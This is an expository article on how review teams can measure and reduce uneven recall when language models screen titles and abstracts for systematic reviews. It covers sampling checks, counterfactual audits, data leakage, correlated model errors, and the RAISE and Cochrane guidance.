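
A review team can look for skew by checking the records its model rejected. Reading all of them would cancel the time savings, so the team has to read only some of them and also test the model itself. The table lists four checks in the order a team might run them.

| Check | What the team can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of the exclusions | Roughly how many eligible studies the model missed | Whether those studies differ from the rest, unless the sample contains many of them |
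| Compare recall between groups of eligible studies | Whether the model misses one kind more often | Why it does |
| Change one detail of a record and screen it again | Whether that detail affects decisions | How many studies the review lost |
| Add known eligible studies to the search results | Whether the model often rejects studies of a certain kind | Whether recall is slightly lower for that kind |

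### Reading a sample of the exclusions

Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen research on US opioid policies (*Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, 2025). In the final test, GPT-4 rejected 41,413 of 43,142 records. Two people read a random sample of 100 rejected records and found no mistakes.

GPT-4 could still have missed many eligible studies. If a share *p* of the exclusions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains no mistakes is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, when *p* is about 3.6%. The sample is compatible with any error rate from zero to 3.6%. At 3.6%, about 1,500 of the 41,413 exclusions would be wrong, which is nearly as many records as GPT-4 kept. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is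 3.7 divided by the number of records checked.

The uncertainty is even clearer in terms of recall. People read the records that GPT-4 kept, and they passed 608 on for further review. If GPT-4 missed 1,500 others, its recall was only 29%. Rubinstein and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of the exclusions were wrong, but even a 1% error rate would mean about 410 missed studies and a recall of 60%. To show that recall was at least 95%, they would have had to read about 4,500 exclusions without finding an eligible study. They acknowledge that their error rate may be less acceptable for a meta-analysis that needs every eligible study.

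Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample can make recall look perfect when it isn't. People who evaluate their own system and report only a point estimate have an incentive to check fewer records, because doing so makes them less likely to find a mistake.

Recent reviews often use small samples. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) maps the design of AI benchmarks, *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia* covers brain-imaging studies, and *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) covers software testing. The last column of the table below gives the upper 95% limit on the number of eligible records still missing.

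| Review | Exclusions | Checked | Eligible | Could still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein and colleagues | 41,413 | 100 | 0 | About 1,500 |
| *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* | 131,525 | 50 | 0 | About 9,400 |
| *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia* | 663 | 66 | 0 | 34 |
| *LLM-Based Test Oracles* | 2,067 | 207 | 1 | About 50 |

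The benchmark figure is approximate because the team drew ten abstracts from each year instead of sampling purely at random. In the brain-imaging review, the check alone could have missed 34 records, more than the 24 that the model (Claude) had proposed for inclusion or full-text reading.

Reviews with the same error rate among exclusions can have very different recall. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 exclusions and found seven eligible papers. The estimated error rate was 4.5%, higher than the worst case for the opioid review. But the review had 1,522 eligible papers and few exclusions, so that rate works out to only about 21 more missed papers and a recall of 98.6%. Teams should convert the error rate into a number of missed studies and compare it with the number found.

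*LLM4SCREENLIT* advises against binomial intervals, the kind used above, because abstracts aren't independent. It recommends repeatedly drawing subsamples from the checked records instead. However, if the team picks exclusions at random from a fixed list, the random selection is enough to justify the binomial calculation. Subsampling also can't help when the sample contains no mistakes, because its subsamples won't contain any either.

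Measuring a model's agreement with human reviewers is a poor substitute for checking its exclusions. The protocol *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* calls for refining a model's prompt on batches of 300 random abstracts until the model agrees with people on at least 98% of them. Like accuracy, agreement can be high even if the model rejects every eligible study.

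### Sampling where mistakes are likely

A team can find more missed studies with the same amount of reading by concentrating on the exclusions most likely to be wrong. These include records with short or missing abstracts, those the model rejected with low confidence, and those from groups the team suspects the model misses.

Suppose the model in the tai chi review wrongly rejected five trials among its 4,163 exclusions, and four of the five are among 263 excluded records with vague or missing abstracts. If the team reads 200 exclusions at random, it has a 22% chance of finding at least one of the five. If it instead reads a random 150 of the 263 and a random 50 of the other exclusions, its chance is 97%.

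The team then has to correct for having read some groups more heavily than others. The estimated error rate is

*p̂* = Σ (*N*ₕ / *N*) × (*k*ₕ / *n*ₕ),

where *N*ₕ is the number of exclusions in group *h*, *N* is the total, *n*ₕ is the number that the team read in that group, and *k*ₕ is the number of those that were eligible. The software vulnerability review used this formula with its 41 reasons for exclusion as the groups, and sampled at least two records from each. Seven mistakes in 122 records is 5.7%, but the weighted estimate is 4.5% because the sample over-represented small groups.

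The review reports a 95% interval of 0.7% to 8.4%, which is probably too narrow because the variance formula assigns no uncertainty to a group when none of its sampled records were eligible, even if only two were sampled. Targeted reading is similarly poor for ruling out mistakes, though it is good for finding them. If the tai chi team read fifty records from the larger group and found no eligible trials, that group could still contain up to about 275 missed trials.

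A review team can also run several models and read every record on which they disagree, since at least one model must be wrong. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend this, and they also suggest asking the models for probabilities and starting with records near 0.5, although models rarely give that exact value.

Reading only the records on which models disagree misses eligible studies that every model rejects. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* found that models usually agree, with an average Gwet's AC1 of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two Llama models identified 67.5% and 80% of the eligible studies in a hand-labelled sample. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would reject 6.5% of the eligible studies. If the weaker model also missed everything that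 the stronger one did, both would reject 20%. The team should therefore also read a random sample of the records that every model rejected.

### Comparing recall between groups

To measure differential recall, the team divides the eligible studies into groups and calculates the share of each group that the model kept. Useful groupings include language, country, study design, publication venue and direction of result. This is easiest with a completed review that people screened in full, because the team needs to know which eligible studies the model missed. Someone also has to label each study, ideally without knowing what the model decided. Labeling the direction of a result usually requires reading the full text.

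Detecting a difference takes more eligible studies than most reviews have. Suppose that the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the true recalls are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p̄*, the number of eligible studies needed in each group is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

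| Recall in one group | Recall in the other | Eligible studies needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | About 50 |
| 95% | 85% | About 140 |
| 95% | 90% | About 435 |

The groups are rarely the same size. If a fifth of the eligible studies belong to the smaller group and its recall is 85%, the team needs roughly 80 studies in that group and 310 in the other to detect the gap. The five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* had only 18 to 68 eligible records each. A team could detect only a very large gap from a single review of that size, and a non-significant difference would be almost no evidence that the model's recall is the same for both groups.

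Researchers therefore need to pool results from several reviews. Eight reviews, each with 10 eligible non-English studies and 40 eligible English ones, would provide 80 non-English and 320 English studies. Pooling works only if all eight teams used the same model and a similar prompt, and each published its decision on every record.

Pooling studies from several reviews can show a gap in recall between languages even when no single review has one. Suppose one review has an easy topic, with 90 eligible English studies and 10 others, and the model's recall is 95% for both groups. Another review has a hard topic, with 10 eligible English studies and 90 others, and recall is 75% for both. The combined recall is 93% for English studies and 77% for the others, even though recall was the same for both groups within each review. This risk is realistic because *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled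 in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* found that performance varied more between reviews than between models. Researchers should calculate the gap within each review and then average the gaps.

Researchers should count studies instead of records, because one study often has several publications, such as a protocol, a main report and a conference abstract, and a model may reject them all for the same reason. Counting each publication separately can make a result look more certain than it is. Researchers should also choose their main comparison in advance, because testing five unrelated groupings gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm even if there are no real differences.

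### Changing one detail at a time

A counterfactual audit can isolate a cause of a difference in recall, which the difference alone doesn't reveal. To adapt the audit to screening, the team takes real records and changes one detail, such as the journal, the institution or the authors' names, while keeping the title, abstract and criteria the same. The model then decides whether to include each version, as it would in ordinary screening.

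The team must first measure how often the model's decisions change when it screens the same records again under the same conditions. The two identical GPT-5.4 runs by Figalová and colleagues disagreed on 8.3% of all records. If the team screened each version of a record only once, it could therefore conclude that a journal's name had changed 8% of decisions when the name had no effect. The existing audit of prestige in paper recommendations is also hard to interpret because it lacks this baseline.

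Noise depends on the set-up as well as the model. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, ran each combination of model and batch size ten times, with the records always in the same order. With 400 records per prompt, the 95% interval for GPT-5 mini's average recall was 39% to 57%. With one record per prompt, the interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 85% to 86%. The audit should therefore use the same batch size and settings as the real screening.

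The direction of the changes can also help a team distinguish bias from noise. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, as they did in the gaze review, where the first GPT-5.4 run kept 14 eligible studies that the second rejected, and the second kept 15 that the first rejected. Bias should shift decisions mostly one way. Suppose a team replaces famous journals with obscure ones on 1,000 records and 95 decisions change. If 60 records go from kept to rejected and 35 go from rejected to kept, noise alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. The net change is 25 records, or 2.5%, which is a much better estimate of the bias than the 9.5% of decisions that changed.

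A practical audit could work as follows:

1. Choose records that include plenty of eligible and borderline studies.
2. Screen the original version of each record several times to measure the noise.
3. Screen the changed version the same number of times.
4. Make a harmless change as well, such as replacing one obscure journal with another, to check whether any change to the text affects decisions.
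5. Count the decisions that change in each direction, and compare the result with the noise and with the harmless change.

The audit covers only details that the team's normal prompt includes. Some features are also difficult to change on their own. A translated abstract may be clearer or vaguer than the original, and replacing a positive result with a null one may change the length of the text. The team also can't learn from an audit how many studies the model has missed. For example, a journal's name might change 2% of decisions in a review where no eligible study came from an obscure journal.

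### Seeding the search with known studies

If a team suspects that its process misses a certain kind of study, it can collect eligible examples before it starts. The tai chi team might look for small trials in a Chinese database, a trial register, or the reference lists of reviews in other languages. It would then check whether its search found these seed studies, add any missing ones to the results, and screen everything together without marking the seeds.

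The team can then tell search problems from screening problems. If the search finds three of ten Chinese trials and the model keeps all ten, the team needs to improve the search rather than the prompt. This check is especially useful for tools that search and screen in one step, although some of them don't allow users to add records.

Ten seed studies are enough to reveal only a serious problem. If the model's recall for such studies is 50%, it will almost certainly reject at least one. If its recall is 80%, it has an 11% chance of keeping all ten, and at 90% the chance is 35%. Even if the model keeps all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall extends down to 69%. If it keeps 30 out of 30, the interval extends down to 88%.

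Seeds may also be easier to screen than the studies the team is worried about. Studies are easier to collect as seeds when experts remember them, databases index them well, or other authors cite them. A study that the team could not find might have the sort of abstract that the model rejects. If the team revises its prompt until the model keeps every seed, it needs new seeds to test the revised prompt.

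### Has the model already seen the answers?

Many teams choose a model because it scored well on published reviews. Those scores may be too high because of data leakage. A published review lists the studies it included, and its authors may also post their screening decisions online. If a model's training text contained this material, the model may reproduce some of the right answers from it, which it can't do for a new review question.

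Leakage, where a model's training data includes the published review used to test it, could hide skew as well as inflate average recall. The review's list of included studies contains obscure trials as well as famous ones, so a model that has memorized the list might keep an awkwardly translated trial that it would reject in a new review. Training on the trial itself doesn't create the same mismatch, because the training data will also contain many of the older studies in a new review.

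Researchers can avoid leaked decisions in two ways. They can run a prospective test, in which the model screens records for a review that is still under way, so the decisions don't yet exist and can't be in its training text. Or they can use reviews published after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *LLM4SCREENLIT* found that nine of 29 evaluations were prospective. Among the retrospective ones, only Tran and colleagues (2023) reported using reviews published after the release of GPT-3.5, the model they tested. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* reports 97.1% recall and 37.7% specificity for that test. High recall is therefore possible without leaked decisions, at least when the model also keeps most of the ineligible records.

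The prospective test by Figalová and colleagues found a recall of about 83% for GPT-5.4. Fagerberg and colleagues found recalls of 95% to 100% when they tested four models on a published Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks, with 100 records per prompt. They couldn't rule out leakage because the review had appeared online in 2024, with earlier versions before that. Leakage could explain the gap in recall, but so could the difficulty of the gaze review, which people also found hard to screen.

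A fairer comparison uses the same models on older and newer reviews. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* gives results for three models on five reviews. The older reviews had more time to enter the training text, so leakage should raise recall on them.

| Model | Recall, reviews from 2020–2021 | Recall, reviews from 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 37 of 39 (95%) | 142 of 142 (100%) |
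| Llama | 38 of 39 (97%) | 138 of 142 (97%) |
| Qwen | 33 of 39 (85%) | 115 of 142 (81%) |

Newer reviews show no consistent drop. However, 39 studies are too few to detect a moderate effect, and the two sets of reviews cover different questions.

Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026), in *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, compared models' performance on items from before and after the training cutoff, but for data extraction rather than screening. Three models extracted details such as title, author and year from news items about AI and work. Accuracy was 66% to 75% on older items and 85% to 89% on the 27 items published after the cutoff. Shafqat and colleagues think the newer items were easier because most were uniformly structured articles from major outlets. The results show no sign that leakage inflated the scores, but such a large difference in difficulty could have hidden that effect.

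Mäntylä and colleagues used a design that could separate the two. They repeated the search from their earlier review of time pressure in software engineering and had people and models screen 137 papers published after that review. Agreement between people and models was the lowest of the six reviews in the study (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the models had also combined the review's criteria wrongly, and the study had no matching test on papers from the original search. A team could run the same model on both sets of papers, with fresh human decisions for each. The topic and criteria would stay the same, but the model could not have remembered the review's decisions about the newer papers.

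No comparison has yet shown that leakage substantially inflates screening scores, but none has been large or well matched enough to rule it out. The safest evidence for a particular review comes from testing the model on a random sample of that review's own records, which people label before they see the model's decisions.

### Errors in the human reference list

All these measures of recall depend on a list of eligible studies, and the people who made the list may have missed some. Evaluations that use a published review as the reference usually don't account for this. For example, in the comparison by Sanghera and colleagues on about 120,000 records, the original Cochrane reviewers have a recall of 100% because their own decisions define which records are eligible.

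A skewed reference list can also hide skew in a model. In the hypothetical results below, the reviewers missed more trials from community centres than from hospitals, and the model tended to miss the same trials.

| | Hospital trials | Community-centre trials |
|---|---|---|
| Truly eligible | 100 | 100 |
| Found by the reviewers | 96 | 80 |
| Found by the reviewers and kept by the model | 88 | 72 |
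| Missed by the reviewers but kept by the model | 2 | 5 |
| Model's apparent recall | 92% | 90% |
| Model's true recall | 90% | 77% |

Measured against the reviewers' list, the gap is about 2 percentage points. The true gap is 13 points.

Even a careful prospective test can have an incomplete list of eligible studies. In the gaze review, nobody read the full text of 209 records that all four original screeners had rejected, and the team couldn't obtain another 63 papers. Before that, one person had removed 4,160 records by title alone, and nobody checked those decisions. If a tenth of the 209 unread papers were eligible, the recall of the first GPT-5.4 run would fall from 82.6% to about 77%.

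Some researchers think the search for a perfect reference is misguided. In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, argues that a well-documented, transparent process can be an acceptable standard because people already tolerate some error in fully manual reviews. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether a review is good enough to use, but a transparent process can still repeatedly miss one kind of study. *LLM4SCREENLIT* also points out that we lack good information on how many studies the usual two-reviewer process misses.

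Teams can improve the list by judging disputed records again. Mäntylä and colleagues found four papers that researchers had wrongly rejected and a model had kept. Both human screeners had overlooked one that was mainly about time pressure and improvisation in a software team. The researchers changed their minds after reading the models' reasons. Reading those reasons can help reviewers notice something they missed, but it can also lead them to make a mistake.

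Fagerberg and colleagues re-examined records when all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 contradicted the original label. Two reviewers saw both the earlier human decision and the models' unanimous decision, then changed five labels from "include" to "exclude". The changes may well have been right, since the Cochrane team had listed every publication connected to an eligible trial, including some that didn't meet the criteria themselves. But each change turned a model's apparent miss into a correct exclusion. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had rejected all five, its recall at 100 records per prompt would have been about 95% under the original labels, instead of 100%.

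Hiding the earlier decisions is more reliable. Two people who didn't do the original screening would read the full texts in shuffled order, without seeing what the model or the first reviewers decided or why. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* did part of this by hiding the model's labels and explanations and shuffling the records. The texts should include a random sample of records that both the model and the first reviewers rejected, because mistakes they share don't show up as disagreements.

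## What reduces the skew, and what do review bodies require?

A remedy helps only if it acts on the cause of the error. For example, hiding a journal's name won't help a model recognize a trial as relevant if the abstract never mentions falls, and a better prompt can't recover a study that the search missed. Nobody appears to have tested whether any remedy reduces differences in recall between kinds of study. The available experiments measure overall recall or a combined score such as F1, so applying their results to skew requires some inference.

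### Hiding details the model doesn't need

The easiest protection against prestige bias is to show the model only the title and abstract. Telling a model to ignore prestige leaves the journal's name visible, and such instructions worked only partly in the recommendation tests. In Song and colleagues' study, hiding the source weakened search agents' preferences, but no one seems to have tested this on screening decisions.

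Hiding metadata from the model takes almost no effort, but it leaves clues in the text, such as place names, and doesn't fix the problems caused by vague abstracts or unfamiliar terms. A team can still apply criteria about publication date or language with a database filter before the model sees anything. It should also keep the metadata in its own files so that it can compare recall between groups.

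### Sending uncertain records to a person

When an abstract leaves out something the criteria mention, a model may treat the omission as a reason to exclude the study. Mäntylä and colleagues describe a paper on estimating software effort whose title and abstract never mentioned expert judgement, the subject of the review. The model rejected it, but the researchers kept it in case the full text was relevant. A prompt can tell the model to keep such papers by adding a third answer, "unclear", and stating that missing information is never grounds for exclusion.

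*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, sent human reviewers every record that was marked "possible" or had no abstract. After abstract screening, 1,484 records remained, of which 602 (41%) had no abstract. Rejecting records without abstracts by default would have excluded all 602.

Software defaults can also exclude studies. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation program counted any answer without a recognisable decision as an exclusion. In a live review, a person should read the records that produce such answers.

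Many teams use a model's self-reported confidence to decide which records people check. For *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, people checked records on which two Llama models disagreed or gave a confidence below 80%. The models generated these percentages when prompted, so people would not have checked a record that both models got wrong with high confidence.

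The numbers in that review are also hard to reconcile. People judged 80 of 150 randomly sampled records relevant, which implies about 1,000 relevant records among the 1,888 screened, but only 390 went on to full-text reading. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the process rejected hundreds of records that the sample's labellers would have kept.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review*, a stronger model, GPT-4.1, rechecked records that GPT-4.1 mini had judged with confidence below 0.9. The second check covered 13% of the records in ten reviews and raised the average F1 score from 0.552 to 0.563. F1 can rise while recall falls, so this small gain doesn't show that the models missed fewer eligible studies. At half a minute per record, people would need about five and a half hours to recheck 13% of the 5,000 tai chi records.

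### Lowering the bar for inclusion

A team can also keep records that a tool rates as unlikely to be eligible. *Streamlining systematic reviews with large language models using prompt engineering* compared two cut-offs in Rayyan on 14,439 records. With the stricter one, people had to read 5,470 records, and the process kept 19 of 20 eligible studies. With the more lenient one, they had to read 8,131, which took about 27 more hours, and the process kept all 20. A language model in the same test also kept all 20 and left only 3,280 records for people to read, though with so few eligible studies its true recall could be as low as 83%.

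Lowering the cut-off for inclusion reduces the effect of a skewed preference without removing the preference. In the earlier example of a familiarity penalty, a borderline record had a 62% chance of inclusion if it was a familiar kind of study and 38% if it was not. A cut-off of 50% keeps only the familiar one. A cut-off of 20% keeps both, and the penalty then affects only the inclusion of records that would have scored between 20% and 40% if they were familiar. Fewer eligible studies should fall in that range, so the gap in recall should shrink, though not by much if the model gives the unfamiliar studies very low scores.

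### Teaching the model with the review's own records

Examples can show a model how a team interprets its criteria, which may help it handle unfamiliar terms and avoid reading the criteria too narrowly. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* groups a review's records by meaning and takes one included and two excluded records from each group as examples. The prompt for each new record then includes the examples most similar to it. The average F1 score was 0.458 without examples, 0.508 with randomly chosen ones and 0.552 with this method.

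Drawing examples from every group should make recall more even, because a random draw may contain only the most common kind of study. But the researchers worked with finished reviews, so they already knew which records were eligible. A team starting a new review would first have to find an eligible study in each group. The method also used only three to ten groups per review, so a rare kind of study might not get its own group.

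Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Yamoah and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 315 labelled abstracts from a review of generative AI in computer science education, then tested it on 8,277 other records from the same review.

| Model | Eligible records kept | Ineligible records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34 of 34 | 6.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 31 of 34 | 86.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the model missed no eligible studies because it kept nearly every study it screened. Fine-tuning made it useful, but it then missed three eligible studies, and the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 77% to 97%. It made identical decisions in three runs with different amounts of randomness, so running it again would not have recovered those studies.

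Training took about two minutes. Finding the examples took more work, because the training set included 121 of the roughly 172 records that people had marked for inclusion. A team using this method would have to find most of its eligible studies by hand before the model could help. If those studies were mostly English-language hospital trials, fine-tuning could also make the model favor similar studies.

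### Why agreement between models is weak reassurance

One paper that Mäntylä and colleagues examined mentioned time pressure only in a vague sentence about its results. The researchers thought it clearly belonged in their review of time pressure, but both models rejected it. If people had read only the records on which the models disagreed, they would have missed it.

How often this happens depends on how closely the models' mistakes are related. Suppose each of two models misses a share *m* of the eligible studies, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

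*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If each model misses 10%, the results are as follows:

| Correlation between misses | Eligible studies that both reject | Share of one model's misses that the other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 73% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

In the gaze review, the misses of the two matching GPT-5.4 runs had a correlation of about 0.68. Among the confirmed eligible studies, the review lead's misses had a correlation close to zero with the first run's misses.

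Those runs used the same model, and two different models should overlap less. The evidence on how much less comes from other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a team that chooses the two best models may get two that make many of the same mistakes.

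In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Overlapping training text is a likely reason models share such errors, but Kim and colleagues examined company, design and size, not training text.

A screening model can be wrong about an eligible study only by excluding it, so the figures for matching wrong answers don't carry over directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure of whether two models fail on the same records. Among cases where at least one of the two is wrong, it calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Applied to the eligible studies in the gaze review, this measure is 58% for the two GPT-5.4 runs and 9% for the review lead and the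 first run.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles screening, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 jobs. They then simulated firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. This shows that adding models can leave the same people excluded, though the 20% isn't an error rate, because some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor matches.

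Majority voting can do worse than one good model. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right.

A safer rule for screening is to keep a record if any model accepts it, but this can leave many more records to review. Mäntylä and colleagues used models to pick out studies conducted in the software industry from 445 papers. A researcher chose 33. Requiring three models to agree produced 43 papers. Accepting a paper if either of two models chose it would have produced 228, because one of them accepted papers for almost any mention of industry.

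Models can't copy each other if neither sees the other's answers, which is how *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* used DeepSeek and Mistral models. They can still share mistakes that each learned separately from similar text, and the review warns against treating the two models as statistically independent.

### Do people remain independent of the model?

A human second screener is the best-supported remedy for mistakes that models share. In the gaze review, the lead and GPT-5.4 together missed far fewer eligible studies than two runs of GPT-5.4 did, but the lead screened without using the model's answers. A person who sees the model's "exclude" and a plausible reason for it may be less likely to notice that the study is eligible.

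No published experiment seems to have measured this effect in screening. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* tested a related task and could have come close. It studied reviewers who used RobotReviewer, a program that suggests how to rate a trial's risk of bias. The researchers had planned to include fully manual assessment, but neither of the two project leaders wanted it, so they compared two automated procedures and had no group that worked without suggestions.

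Suppose the model misses 10% of eligible studies, a person working alone misses 13%, and a study is kept if either selects it. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1.3%. But if seeing the model's rejections persuades the person to drop 30% of the rejected studies they would otherwise have kept, together they miss 3.9%, three times as many. The model rejected all of these missed studies, so any skew in its rejections passes into the final result.

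The solution is for the person to decide before seeing the model's verdict. This takes as much time as ordinary human screening, so many teams show people the model's answer or only the disagreements. A faster compromise is to hide the model's answer only for certain kinds of record, such as those with short abstracts or in languages where the team has reason to doubt the model. Checking a random sample of the other exclusions in the same way would give some protection against problems the team didn't expect.

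### Finding studies by other routes

Regional and non-English databases can supply studies that the main databases don't cover, but they require a lot of screening. *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* reports finding one relevant non-English study for about every 340 papers screened. Adding these databases doesn't help if the model then rejects the new records, so a team should check the model's recall in each new language before relying on it there.

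Researchers are supposed to enter a trial in a public register before they know its results, so a trial that finds no benefit should leave the same kind of record as one that finds a benefit. An entry usually lists the planned outcomes. The register entry for the tai chi trial whose abstract reports only balance might list falls, which would give the screener the missing information. Registers are much less useful for observational studies and older trials.

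Following citations can recover a rejected study, but it is more likely to work if the study is well known. Suppose a review has found 45 eligible trials and checks their reference lists. If each trial has a 10% chance of citing a particular missing study, at least one will almost certainly cite it. If each has a 1% chance, the probability that at least one cites it is only 36%. Studies that contradict the accepted view or appear in another language may well be cited this rarely.

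Searching forwards, for newer papers that cite the studies already found, partly corrects this, because an obscure trial that nobody has cited will often cite a famous one. This works only if a citation index covers the obscure trial's journal, and a trial from a separate research tradition may not cite the expected papers. People should screen the records found this way, or at least those the model has already rejected, because the same model would probably repeat its mistake.

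### What the guidance asks of authors

The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis). According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, it began as a single paper in September 2024 and became a set of three in summer 2025, which has since been updated twice. The first paper sets out what each group should do, the second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them.

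In October 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence and JBI, an evidence-synthesis organisation at the University of Adelaide, backed RAISE in a joint position statement by Flemyng (2025) and twelve co-authors. Under the statement, review authors are responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. They may use a tool if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity, and people must oversee it. They must also report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study is eligible. They should give the tool's version, dates of use, evidence that it works, and its limitations, including potential biases and their likely effect.

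The joint statement suggests that AI could act as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, where one person often screens alone. It doesn't say whether that person should decide before seeing the AI's answer.

The March 2026 edition of the third RAISE paper sorts uses of AI into five categories, reproduced by Cochrane, that run from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". Screening falls under "requires validation within the review", so a team must test the tool on its own review and find it adequate, for example by showing that it performs about as well as people. AI search agents are acceptable for exploring the literature but not for the formal search. According to a summary by Nested Knowledge, which sells a screening tool, RAISE also warns that rules for stopping ranked screening early are "largely overconfident".

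Cochrane's head of editorial policy, Ella Flemyng, explains how to apply this in *Right tool, right job*. The current recommendation for every tool built on a language model is to "proceed with mitigations", meaning that people check the tool's output or the team validates the tool within the review. A team may reject a tool that has no published validation in a relevant setting, or whose only evidence comes from its developer. Cochrane taught the same approach in an October 2026 webinar, *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*.

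Validation within a review is difficult because few of the records are eligible. If the tai chi team labelled a random 500 of its 5,000 records, it would expect to find only about five eligible trials. That is too few to estimate overall recall, let alone recall for trials in community centres.

### What it asks of developers

The joint statement asks developers to publish full evaluations of their tools and to state publicly how the tools work and what limitations and potential biases they have. Its two examples of bias come from training or testing a tool only on English data or only on open-access data. The first RAISE paper, which Cochrane quotes in an account of how it selects tools, also tells developers to publish null results from their evaluations. It says they should not market a tool without robust evidence or deploy systems that may amplify publication bias.

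Neither the joint statement nor these published accounts of RAISE contain a requirement to report error rates by type of study. A developer could disclose that it tested a tool only in English without measuring how the tool performs in other languages. A review team could report 95% recall without saying whether the 5% of relevant studies it missed all had null results. Covidence says it publishes confidence intervals that show how its AI features perform across types of review. These are more informative than one average, but they don't show whether a feature misses certain types of study within a review.

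National bodies give more general advice. NICE, which produces health guidance for England, has a position statement on AI. According to King's College London, its aims include pointing to existing regulations and good practice and helping committees critique AI methods. None of these listed aims sets an error limit. Canada's Drug Agency stresses transparency and rigour and encourages using AI only where it is appropriate and valuable, according to *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*.

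There is no agreed standard even for overall recall. Flemyng wrote in 2026 that the field has no consensus on how good an AI tool must be. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening* reports that Cochrane requires 99% recall for tools that replace human screening, but that figure probably comes from Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials, which has the narrower task of recognising a study design.

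### Can Cochrane's own trial detect uneven recall?

Cochrane is testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, in a study called CESAR (Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods). Cochrane chose them from 48 submissions and has five more in reserve. The study's leader, Gerald Gartlehner, describes its design in a 2026 presentation to the US National Academies. He also discloses that RTI International, one of his institutions, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024, and says he has no personal ties to either company.

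The design borrows from the platform trials that tested many Covid-19 treatments at once. In 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, the study compares the usual human work with partly and fully automated abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The human results serve as a shared control for every tool. The researchers can drop a tool that performs badly and add another without restarting the study.

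CESAR measures accuracy, time and ease of use, and runs the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results change. The researchers will also grade errors by severity and examine how they affect meta-analyses and the certainty of the evidence. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner calls CESAR the first study that aims to quantify these effects. Researchers had already quantified such effects for older tools by replaying completed reviews, but CESAR would do so in reviews still under way.

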